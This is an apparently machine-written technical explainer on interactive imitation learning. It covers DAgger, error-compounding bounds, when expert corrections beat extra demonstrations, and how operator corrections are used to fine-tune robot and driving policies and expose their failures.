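# Interactive imitation learning as a way to improve a trained model and find its unsafe behaviour before deployment

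## What is interactive imitation learning?

Interactive imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by letting it try and having an expert correct it. The machine first learns from recordings of the expert at work. It then acts by itself, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, including those it got into by mistake. Engineers retrain it on the corrections and run it again. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes this as common practice for robots and reserves the term for feedback from people, but the founding work of around 2010 sometimes used a planning program as the expert.

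The corrections improve the machine and leave a record of the situations in which it goes wrong. That record matters to anyone deciding whether the machine is safe to deploy.

### A car that drifts from the lane centre

In a car that has to keep to its lane, for example, a camera takes an image several times a second, and a rule turns each image into a steering angle. This rule is called a policy, and it is now usually a neural network. The policy being trained is called the learner. A state is a situation in which the policy must choose an action, so here each image is a state. One drive from start to finish is a rollout, and the expert is a human driver.

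The obvious way to train the policy is to record the driver and fit the network to match the driver's steering on each recorded image. This is behavioural cloning, i.e., supervised learning on demonstrations alone. An early success was ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN's network as having a single hidden layer of five units.

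A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recording holds almost no images from the edge of the road and no example of how to get back from there. At some point the network will steer a little wrong. The car is then slightly off centre, the image looks slightly unfamiliar, and the next steering angle is likely to be worse. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues trained a network at NVIDIA on about 72 hours of human driving. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), they warned that with the driver's data alone the car would "slowly drift off the road".

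*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game from a driver's demonstrations. The policy predicted the driver's steering well on the driver's images but still left the road, and the usual faults of machine learning did not explain why. The model was not too simple, since a linear predictor is adequate for that task. It had not merely memorised its training data, because its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors. A very large set of demonstrations did not help either.

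NVIDIA's remedy needed no further help from the driver. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the central one, showed the road as it would look from an off-centre car, and software generated further shifts and rotations. The engineers labelled each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. This works when engineers know beforehand which deviations will occur and can compute the right response, as they can for lane keeping. It is much harder to list the deviations in advance for a robot hand that has half dropped a cup, or a car facing a badly marked diversion. Interactive methods instead find the deviations from the learner's own mistakes.

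### How small errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases. This is roughly true for a spam filter, because its verdict on one message does not change the next message, but it is false for a driving policy, whose actions help determine the states it encounters next. The resulting difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it acts is called covariate shift. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls it distribution shift.

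Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much worse than the expert a learner can do when its mistakes compound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in states drawn from the expert's own runs. The learner's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The learner may make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each. That mistake may leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, where it can incur a penalty of up to 1 per step, or up to T in total. Summing over the T steps gives T²ε. If mistakes did not spread to later steps, the sum would be Tε.

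This is a worst case, and many tasks are kinder. It is not an artefact of a loose proof, however. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T, among them an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006. A program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, using the previous symbol as its input. In training that input is always correct, and the program errs with probability ε. At test time it has to use its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes over T symbols can reach

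T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

A sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol determines the next gives exactly this result. Once the program gets a symbol wrong, applying the correct rule produces another wrong symbol, and this continues until the program misapplies the rule again. The chance of being wrong at step t is therefore (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and adding this up over all steps gives the formula. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of error rises from 0.1% at the first symbol to about 9% at the hundredth. The expected total is about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always worked from correct earlier symbols. For a sequence of 1,000 symbols, the expected total is about 284 mistakes, compared with 1.

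In all these cases, the score on a test using recorded expert data would be the same, 99.9% correct. Similarly, the car's accuracy on the driver's images is a poor predictor of where it will be after ten minutes of its own steering.

When the task is short, a direct solution is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy runs for one step, then the expert takes over, and the second policy is trained on what the expert does next. Those two policies then run in sequence before the expert takes over again, and so on. Each policy then learns from the kind of states it will later face, and later policies learn to repair the errors of earlier ones. Bagnell notes that this brings the number of mistakes back to about Tε. But a drive has thousands of steps, so training a separate policy for each is impractical.

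### The DAgger procedure

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described in a 2011 paper, uses the same idea but needs only one policy at a time. In outline, it works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers store each state together with the expert's action.
2. They train a policy on this dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
3. They run the policy, with the expert mixed in: at each step the expert's action takes effect with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
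4. For every state visited, whoever was acting, the expert supplies the action it would have chosen. These pairs join the dataset.
5. The engineers train a new policy on the whole dataset, old data included, and return to step 3 with a smaller β.
6. After a set number of rounds they keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the driver's demonstrations all lie within 20 centimetres of the lane centre, and the first policy pulls slightly to the right. In the first round of correction β is zero, so the learner steers alone. The car drifts 30 centimetres off centre, then 60, then a metre. The driver turns gently left at 30 centimetres and hard left at a metre, but the driver's wheel is disconnected from the car, which runs onto the shoulder. These corrections add images from the edge of the road, paired with the steering that leads back, which the dataset lacked before. The next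 policy learns from both these images and the original demonstrations.

In the second round this policy corrects itself at 30 centimetres and seldom drifts as far as 60. But on a long left-hand bend it overcorrects and crosses towards the opposite lane. The first policy never did this because it left the road before reaching the bend. The driver labels these new states and training starts again. The old images stay in the dataset so that the policy keeps what it has learnt about straight road.

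The mixing weight β helps because early policies are bad and can spend most of a run in places that no later policy will visit. If the driver's steering takes effect half of the time, the car hovers between 30 and 60 centimetres and yields more useful images before it leaves the road. However, these are no longer quite the states the learner would reach on its own. Even with β at 0.1, the learner has only about one chance in 38,000 of steering through 100 steps without the expert acting. DAgger therefore requires the average of β over the rounds to shrink towards zero. The simplest choice, which Ross and colleagues found often works best, is to let the expert act alone in the first round and the learner act alone in every later round. Their guarantee for the whole procedure replaces T²ε with a bound that grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's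 mistakes with little further loss.

### How the expert gives the correct action

The procedure requires the expert to supply an action but does not specify how. A person can do this in three ways, which yield different data.

The person may label each state from a recording after the run, or label live while the learner acts, as with the disconnected steering wheel. Either way, the person's actions have no effect on the machine, and people find this hard. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had a pilot correct a small drone by joystick as it flew itself among trees. Without feeling the drone respond, the pilot tended to command turns that were too sharp and to react late to sudden moves. The researchers drew a line on his screen to show roughly where his command would have taken the drone, and let him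 label afterwards from a replay at a third of the speed. Labelling from a replay rules out mixing with β, because the expert is not there to act during the run.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people each taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by steering it through the task and once by labelling its own attempts afterwards. With 60 trajectories, the policies trained by steering succeeded 60% of the time and those trained by labelling 40%. The researchers' analysis suggested that participants struggled to give labels after the fact. The robot's failed attempts also put it in positions that call for complicated manoeuvres, which are harder to learn, and a pilot study of ten people cannot fully separate the two causes.

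The third way is to take control. The person grabs the wheel, brings the car back and lets go. This is called an intervention, and the control is human-gated when the person decides when to intervene. The person can drive naturally and see the effect at once, so the actions are likely to be better than labels given without seeing their effect. But the takeover cuts the learner's run short, so the data show how to recover from 60 centimetres but not whether the learner would have recovered by itself or ended in the ditch.

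### Who serves as expert, and where

The expert can be a person or a program. For a kart-racing game, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used a human player, but for *Super Mario Bros.* they used a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which could compute the exact consequences of each move. The learner was given only features of the screen. Such a planner can label 5,000 states a round without fatigue. For a language model, the expert can be a stronger model. The method copies any expert's judgement, including its faults. Osa and colleagues note that when several experts are available, somebody must decide which one to imitate or how to combine them.

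A planner of this kind needs a simulator, or at least a very good model of the world. Failures in a simulator also have no physical consequences. NVIDIA first tested its network on recorded video, altered to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. Whenever the virtual car was more than a metre off centre, the program counted one intervention and put the car back. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that real-world attempts use up time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan.

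This also changes the training data. DAgger requires labels for every state the learner reaches, including crashes. The drone team could not allow crashes, so the pilot took over or forced a landing when one was near. Their training data therefore came only from flight inside a "safe" region. They argued that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay inside that region. If a policy does leave the region, it has not been trained on what to do there.

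### Improving the policy and finding where it fails

The drone flights both improved the model and revealed its unsafe behaviour. After the first round, the drone sometimes flew at large trees in plain view, but by the third it rarely did. Ross and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. In the sparser of two test areas, 29.3% of failures involved an obstacle outside the camera's narrow field of view, typically a tree that the drone had just dodged and then hit sideways. Another 31.7% involved branches, leaves and similar obstacles, which the pilot himself could not always make out in the image. More corrections do little to prevent collisions with trees that the camera does not show, so the researchers proposed a wider view or some memory of recent images. They reached this conclusion from the record of failures and could not have drawn it from the training score.

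How useful such a record is for judging safety depends on the kind of failure. A car that wavers by 20 centimetres makes a frequent error, which appears in every rollout and shrinks with every round of labels. Rare unsafe behaviour does not appear in every rollout. For example, a car may keep its lane perfectly except when the sun is low, the road is wet and a lorry is turning, and then steer into the lorry. A catastrophe is a failure that no later good behaviour can undo or make up for. Rare failures are often catastrophic, but a car may also clip its mirror once a year, which is rare and reparable.

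Training mainly targets the first kind. It minimises the imitation loss, which measures how far the learner's actions depart from the expert's, averaged over states. If the loss simply counts disagreements, a policy that steers differently from the driver but harmlessly in 1% of states has a loss a thousand times higher than one that agrees with the driver everywhere except in one state in 100,000, where it turns into oncoming traffic. Bagnell points out that in driving we may want to minimise the probability of a crash rather than match the driver's actions. He suggests training on an estimate of how hard each mistake would be for the expert to repair, which may require much more data and computation.

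Common performance figures also ignore how serious a mistake is. Bojarski and colleagues scored simulated driving by counting each intervention as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy. An intervention counted the same whether the car was drifting towards an empty shoulder or a cyclist. The T²ε bound doesn't help either, because it assumes that no step has a cost above 1. If the worst step has a cost of K instead, the bound becomes K times T²ε, which is too large to be reassuring if K reflects a death.

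Interaction improves on plain demonstrations here because it shows the expert the dangerous states that the learner's own behaviour leads to, but only if those states come up during training. If the learner meets the lorry in low sun once in 100,000 drives, a few dozen training drives will almost certainly miss it, so the expert won't get to correct how the learner handles it.

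## When does querying the expert beat collecting more demonstrations?

The expert's time is often the scarcest resource in this procedure. The expert can either demonstrate the task again or correct the learner in the states it reaches by itself. The classical argument for corrections is that DAgger's bound grows with T, while the bound for behavioural cloning grows with T². Results since 2024 show that this argument is weaker than it looks in some settings and stronger in others.

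### The cost of one wrong action

Ross and colleagues derive DAgger's bound by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the learner reaches. In the T²ε bound, this average is over the expert's states instead. Let u be the largest extra penalty that one wrong action can cause over the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The smaller u is, the more recoverable the learner's mistakes are.

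Now imagine a series of runs. In run 0 the expert acts throughout. In run 1 the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, in run 2 the learner takes the first two steps, and in run T the learner acts throughout. If J_k is the expected total penalty of run k, then

J_T − J_0 = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}).

Each bracket compares two runs that differ in a single step. In runs k − 1 and k, the learner takes the first k − 1 steps, so both reach step k with the same distribution of states. At step k, the expert acts in run k − 1 and the learner acts in run k. The expert then takes all the remaining steps in both. The bracket gets no contribution when the two choose the same action and at most u when they choose differently, which happens with probability ε_k. Each bracket is therefore at most uε_k, and since the ε_k average to ε over T steps, the learner's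 total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the uTε bound on the extra penalty is 0.2, whereas the T²ε bound is 10. But ε is measured on the expert's states in T²ε and on the learner's own states in uTε. A cloned policy that disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of the expert's states may well disagree far more often in its own. If it disagreed in 5% of its own states, uTε would also be 10. The uTε bound is useful only when the learner has a low error in the states it visits, which DAgger's extra rounds are meant to achieve.

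Whether the bound favours interaction depends on u, the penalty that one mistake can add when the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step a car spends off course. On an ordinary road, a car 60 centimetres off centre may need two steps to get back, so a wrong turn of the wheel adds about 2. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong turn early in the run can add 1 at every remaining step. Then u is close to T, uTε is close to T²ε, and the bound no longer favours interaction. The value of u also depends on the expert, because a clumsy driver takes longer to bring the car back. If the expert's control makes the effect of an earlier mistake fade exponentially, u stays below a fixed value however long the task is.

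The definition of u uses the worst action in any state the learner might reach, however rarely it gets there, so a single unguarded bend is enough to make u large. The bound may then greatly overstate the average loss, because the expression in brackets includes only the loss that the learner's mistakes actually cause.

### Why repeated retraining finds a good policy

The derivation so far shows how well a policy performs if its error is low on the states it visits, but not how to find such a policy. Finding one is difficult because every change to the policy also changes the states on which its error is measured. Ross and colleagues take their solution from online learning, which studies how to make choices before knowing how they will be scored.

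In each round, the predictor picks a policy and then receives a loss for it, and the loss function can change arbitrarily between rounds. The predictor's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. In DAgger, the loss in round i is the imitation loss on the states that policy i reached. DAgger retrains on all the data so far, which means picking the policy that would have done best over the past rounds. This rule is called Follow-The-Leader, and it is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature stays above some fixed positive amount, so that one more round of data moves the lowest point only a little.

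The rest follows quickly. Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy in the learner's class achieves on the states from all N rounds. No regret means that the policies' average loss, each on its own states, is at most ε_N plus a small remainder. At least one of them must do as well as the average. Putting that policy into the first bound gives DAgger's main guarantee: after a number of rounds of order uT, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has an expected total penalty of at most

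J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant.

This guarantee requires a bounded, strongly convex loss that is at least as large as the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert, and the expert's share of control must shrink geometrically over the rounds. It also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With finitely many runs, the guarantee includes an extra sampling term, which matters for rare events. Finally, ε_N must be small, which means some policy in the class must fit the aggregated data. For example, ε_N is large for a drone that cannot see the tree beside it, and more rounds won't reduce it.

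Modern policies don't meet the convexity condition because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect the procedure to work for them, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the policies produced is good, but it does not identify which one. Picking a policy at random carries the same guarantee on average. Deploying the final policy carries no guarantee from this result, so a team needs to run the candidates and compare them to find a good one.

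### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using policies that were linear functions of the screen image. In *Super Tux Kart*, a kart drives at a fixed speed on a track that floats in space, so it can fall off at any point. Training ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labelled images per lap. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds, and never fell after 15. An earlier iterative method, which mixes policies at random, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The cloned policy did not improve as the human player drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and seldom showed how to recover.

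In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policy also got stuck there in early rounds, but the expert labelled those situations with the action it would take, and the policy learnt to jump free. After 20 rounds, it travelled an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the expert act half of the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised this slightly to 3,030, perhaps because the early data contained fewer near-identical images of a stuck Mario.

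The third test shows that interaction can matter little when mistakes do not spread far. The task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Ordinary supervised training got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger got 85.5%, while a program that ignored the previous letter got 82%. The words average about eight letters, and the previous guess is a small part of the input.

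The kart's training took far fewer rounds than the theory suggests, since the number of rounds in the theorem is of order uT and a single lap has about 1,000 steps. But the experiments were small and used simple controllers, and the kart was trained and tested on one track.

### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

For over a decade, theorists read results of this kind as showing that cloning has a particular disadvantage on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) dispute this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They ask how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given performance, rather than taking the error rate ε as given.

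They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy by log(1/p) for each demonstrated action, where p is the probability the policy gave that action. Language models are trained with the same loss. The sum of the loss over a run measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of choices is under the policy.

Suppose the learner chooses among B candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let R be the largest total penalty a run can carry and n the number of demonstrated runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's extra penalty is then at most

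8R log(2B/δ)/n.

The newer bound for cloning depends on the task length T only through R, which equals T if each step can add 1 to it. The older analysis gave a bound of order RT log B/n for cloning, and DAgger's is of order uT log B/n. So when R = T, cloning matches DAgger's growth in T without requiring u to be small.

The proof counts the runs in which learner and expert disagree at least once, rather than counting disagreements at each step. Until the first disagreement, a run by the learner and a run by the expert are identical, so this count is the same whichever of them is acting, and covariate shift does not affect it. Each run with a disagreement loses at most R, however badly it goes afterwards.

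The T²ε bound is still correct for a given ε, but the rate at which ε falls with more data changes. Suppose a policy departs from the expert at random in one step in 1,000, on a task of 100 steps. It departs at least once in about 9.5% of runs, so 30 demonstrations would expose it with a probability of about 95%. A policy that needs around 1,000 demonstrations to expose must concentrate its mistakes, for example by getting all 100 steps wrong in one run in 1,000. It has the same ε of 0.001, but it loses at most 0.1 reward per run on average, rather than the 10 that the T²ε bound allows. The older analysis combined the large number of demonstrations needed to expose the second policy with the high loss possible under the first.

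Foster and colleagues also proved a limit for interactive methods. For any number of runs, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has an expected extra penalty of at least order T/n. This holds even if u is 1 and the learner can ask for the expert's action at every step. Interaction is therefore not guaranteed to reduce the number of whole trajectories needed for every task and policy class.

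One condition is that the policy shares its parameters across steps, as a single network does. If each step has a separate policy, log B grows with T and the older gap between cloning and interactive methods returns. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises a 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues that cloning can need a number of demonstrations that grows with T², while interactive methods can manage with a number that grows with T. Most practical systems use one network throughout, so this exception seldom applies. If the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same state, cloning again needs on the order of T² demonstrations in the worst case, but interactive methods have the same lower bound.

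Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps in experiments that included making a simulated figure walk and playing the Atari game *Beamrider*. They scaled the scores so that the expert's total was the same at every length. As the tasks got longer, the cloned walker's shortfall relative to the expert hardly changed, and the shortfall in *Beamrider* shrank slightly. Longer sequences did make cloning worse when they trained a small language model to close sequences of brackets. They attribute this to the task, because longer sequences required a more complex expert network.

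### When the learner cannot copy the expert

In these experiments the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it was able to represent a perfect copy. This was not guaranteed in the 2011 games. A linear controller may be good enough to drive a kart round a track, but it is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering on every image. In Mario, the expert used the game's internal state, which the learner did not have access to. The central condition of the 2024 theorem therefore probably did not hold in either game, so the failure of cloning in both is compatible with the theorem.

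Foster and colleagues acknowledge that if the best available policy disagrees with the expert in a fixed share of the expert's states, the standard guarantee for cloning again includes a penalty that grows with R times T. They also give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a rule that is very hard to learn, but the second action can easily correct any mistake in the first. Cloning has to learn the hard rule, while DAgger can get the first step wrong, query the expert at the second step and learn the correction from a few runs.

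*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general answer. It considers learners that can represent how good each action is but not which action the expert will take. For example, a driver might pass a parked van equally safely at several speeds and choose between them by some obscure habit. A small network may be unable to predict the choice, yet it can still represent the expected outcome of each speed if the driver carries on from there. That expected outcome is the expert's value function, and u is the largest drop in it that one wrong action can cause.

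Their algorithm, OVI, runs the learner and asks the expert for actions in the states it reaches. It then finds a value function under which the learner's choices look worst compared with the expert's, and adjusts the learner to close the gap. The number of queries depends on how many value functions are possible, not on how complicated the expert's behaviour is. Viano and colleagues prove that no method using only recorded demonstrations can achieve this in general. A learner that aims for equally good outcomes may reach states that the recordings do not cover because the expert did not visit them.

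The experiments compared the methods on simulated control tasks over 50 random seeds, with ten expert trajectories for the offline methods and ten rounds of queries for the interactive ones. OVI did better than behavioural cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Querying the expert was not sufficient by itself, since DAgger also does this and still fell behind OVI. The theory has drawbacks, because OVI trains one step of the task at a time and its guaranteed number of queries grows with the fifth power of the task's length.

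### Counting labels instead of trajectories

The 2024 lower limit counts whole trajectories, but the expert need not label a whole trajectory. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead. In its algorithm, STAGGER, the learner completes a run, the program picks one state from it at random, the expert labels only that state, and the program updates the policy before the next run. Successive labels therefore come from different runs and from an already improved policy, whereas 100 labels from one run all come from the same policy on a single occasion.

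After N labels, STAGGER's extra penalty is at most of order (uT log B)/N. Suppose a label costs C times as much as one state of a demonstration. The money spent on N labels would then buy CN/T demonstrated runs, for which the 2024 bound on cloning is of order (RT log B)/(CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. For example, if the penalty for a run is at most 100 and recovering from a mistake adds a penalty of 2, STAGGER's guarantee is better as long as a label costs much less than 50 demonstrated states. On the mountain road, where u is close to R, it has no advantage even if a label costs the same as a demonstrated state.

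Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps each, with trained networks as experts. When each labelled state counted equally for both methods, STAGGER generally needed fewer labels than cloning to reach a given performance. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on two tasks, Ant and Hopper. The theory assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not strictly cover these tasks, which have continuous actions.

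The accounting also leaves out the effort of running the learner. STAGGER does a full run for every label, which is easy in a simulator but in a car would mean a separate drive for each corrected steering angle. In practice a team would ask for more labels per drive and lose some of the advantage.

Demonstrations and corrections can also work better together. Li and Zhang construct a task in which the learner starts along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Sometimes it moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area, and only the right action there leads back. The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning cannot learn how to leave it. STAGGER without demonstrations learns slowly because its initial policy keeps falling off the cliff, which ends most runs early. A hybrid version first learns the cliff edge from demonstrations, then needs only a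 few corrections to learn how to leave the rest area. In simulation, 800 demonstrated states were enough to make the hybrid clearly more efficient than either method alone.

This supports DAgger's usual practice of starting from demonstrations. It also suggests using demonstrations for places where a mistake is fatal, and corrections for places the expert avoids but from which recovery is possible.

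### Continuous actions

Apart from OVI's guarantee, the bounds so far depend on how often the learner and the expert agree exactly. That makes sense for a program that picks one of four buttons, but a steering angle of 2.31 degrees will almost never equal the expert's angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees n exact samples of a smooth curve. It can predict the curve to within about 1/n on average and still be wrong everywhere, if any difference counts as wrong. ε is then 1, and neither T²ε nor the 2024 bound is useful. One has to measure the size of the error instead, and small errors can then grow.

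In a one-dimensional example, let x be a machine's distance from its intended path. At each step, this distance becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x, plus whatever correction the controller applies. The sign depends on the machine, and the expert knows it but the learner does not. The expert stays exactly on the path, so all its recordings show x = 0 and no correction. A smooth learner's correction near the path is roughly kx, so each step multiplies the distance by either 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. For any k, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.1 or more, so a small initial error can grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. One expert label from a state off the path would reveal the sign.

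Simchowitz and colleagues extend this idea to stable machines, where the effect of a push dies away exponentially if nobody interferes. Even for these machines, they construct tasks on which any smooth, deterministic policy learnt from demonstrations has an execution error that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The learner's imperfect copy of the expert's corrections can destabilise the machine, even though the corrections themselves suit it. In their simulation, cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in execution rose, and random control inputs did better than any learned policy.

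More elaborate policies did better than plain cloning there. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before its next observation. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. But neither remedy helps if the machine is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on a hand. For such systems with enough dimensions, the researchers prove that the error can grow as fast as 2^T over T steps, again up to a ceiling. This applies to any method that learns only from the expert's trajectories, whatever policy it produces. If the learner's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, 20 extra steps can cancel the benefit of a million times as many demonstrations.

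The theorem describes the worst case, and the simulated walker above shows that many continuous tasks are easier. It also concerns demonstrations that stay in a narrow set of states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough and the expert's control stabilises the machine, ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error, even when the machine would be unstable on its own.

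Some methods obtain data from off the expert's path without interaction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses demonstrations in which random noise of a fixed size disturbs the expert's actions, so that the recordings show the expert recovering. In its theoretical setting, this makes repeated queries unnecessary for near-optimal imitation. NVIDIA's shifted camera images serve a similar purpose. Adding noise is practical where small disturbances are harmless, but much less so for a car beside a drop. It also reaches only states near the expert's path, while a badly trained learner may end up far from it.

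### Which assumptions separate the results

The theorems disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things and assume different learners.

| Result | What it counts | What the learner can represent | Actions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Whole trajectories | The expert's exact policy | Exact agreement is possible | No general gain from interaction |
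| Li and Zhang | Labelled states | The expert's exact policy | Finite set | Gain if a label's relative cost is well below R/u |
| Viano and colleagues | Expert queries | The expert's value function | Finite set | Gain that demonstrations alone cannot match in general |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Whole trajectories | An approximation of the expert | Continuous | Narrow demonstrations can fail exponentially |

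A large network that copies another of the same design and chooses from a fixed list of actions is close to the first row. More demonstrations may then be as good as corrections, and they are simpler to collect. A small controller that imitates a human driver is closer to the last two rows. The case for corrections is stronger here because the controller cannot copy the driver exactly, its actions are continuous, and it can recover easily from mistakes on an ordinary road.

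The guarantees for interactive methods also assume that the expert labels the states the learner reaches as reliably as the states the expert would reach itself. This is doubtful for human experts, as the earlier experiment with ten people teaching robots suggested. None of these bounds includes a term for wrong labels, which are worse than expensive ones.

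## How are expert corrections used to improve an existing robot policy?

Robotics teams now usually start from a large network that has already learnt many tasks from demonstrations and does the task at hand most of the time. They want to remove the remaining failures with little human work. The theory of interactive learning doesn't cover how to change such a network with a few dozen corrections, or what to do when the corrections are poor.

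### One round of correction

In *FlowDAgger*, Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) used corrections from an operator to update pretrained policies on eight tasks with real robot arms, then re-tested them. In one task, picking up a block, the pretrained policy succeeded in 73% of 30 runs. An operator then watched further runs, took over when the robot's behaviour was unsatisfactory and showed the right movement. After five such episodes, the researchers updated the policy, and it succeeded in 90% of another 30 runs.

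That is 27 successes instead of 22, which could easily be luck. But success rose on all eight tasks, from an average of 48% to 77%, using 5 to 20 correction episodes per task. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox with two arms, where ten episodes raised success from 13% to 80%.

The re-test is necessary because an update can make the policy worse, at the corrected task or at others. The effect of an update depends largely on how the engineers change the network.

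### Four ways to update the policy

Engineers can retrain the policy from scratch on the old and new data together, as DAgger does. This should preserve the policy's earlier skills, but it takes a lot of computing, and a company that releases a pretrained model may not release its training data. Fifty corrections are also a small share of a large dataset, so they may barely change the policy.

Fine-tuning, which continues from the existing weights and trains on the new data alone, takes less compute than full retraining. This training doesn't penalise changes to the network's behaviour in other situations, so the network may lose skills that the new data don't cover, which researchers call forgetting. A common variant, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights, but these still alter the behaviour of the whole network.

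A residual policy keeps the weights of the pretrained network, or base policy, fixed. A small second network outputs an adjustment, which the controller adds to the base policy's action. If the base policy moves the gripper down by 10 millimetres and the expert's corrections show 12, the second network only has to learn the missing 2. However, the sum may be a movement that the base policy would never have produced.

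Generative policies, such as diffusion policies, turn random noise into an action. Another option is therefore to keep the base policy frozen, as before, and use a small network to choose the noise. The robot then makes only movements that the base policy can already generate.

### Correcting a robot without taking over

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou et al., 2025) tested a residual policy on two tasks that depend on touch. In one, a robot slides its fingers under a book on a shelf, tips it up and pushes it against the shelf wall until it stands. In the other, it fits a thin belt round two pulleys. The base policy for each task was a diffusion policy trained on 150 demonstrations, and it succeeded 40% of the time with the books and 20% with the belt. When the book task failed, the fingers had typically gone in too high and missed the gap, or let go before the book stood. When the belt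 task failed, the belt had typically missed the groove of a pulley.

A person corrects the robot by holding a handle near its fingers while the policy keeps running. The controller lets the arm yield like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, shifts it by about a centimetre. The person can feel where the policy is moving the arm and nudge it. Large corrections take effort, which helps keep the robot in situations similar to those the policy was trained on. The person uses a key on the handle to mark when each correction starts and ends.

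The system records the policy's command, the person's change to it and the contact force. Position alone would not distinguish a finger resting against a book from one pressing hard against it.

The residual policy is a small network with about 2 megabytes of trainable weights, and it reuses the base policy's image processing. The base policy plans about three seconds of movement once a second. The residual policy runs 50 times a second, takes force readings as an extra input, and outputs a change of position and a target force for the next tenth of a second. The robot can therefore react to contact even though the base policy has no force input.

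A network trained only on corrections may also make corrections where none are needed. For the books, the researchers included the uncorrected stretches of each run, labelled with a correction of zero. For the belt, the person held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes and marked each of those runs entirely as a correction, even where the change was tiny. The researchers also sampled the moments just after a correction began four times as often during training, which show where the policy goes wrong and how to respond. When they also sampled the moments just before a correction more often, the success rate fell, because those moments contain the mistake.

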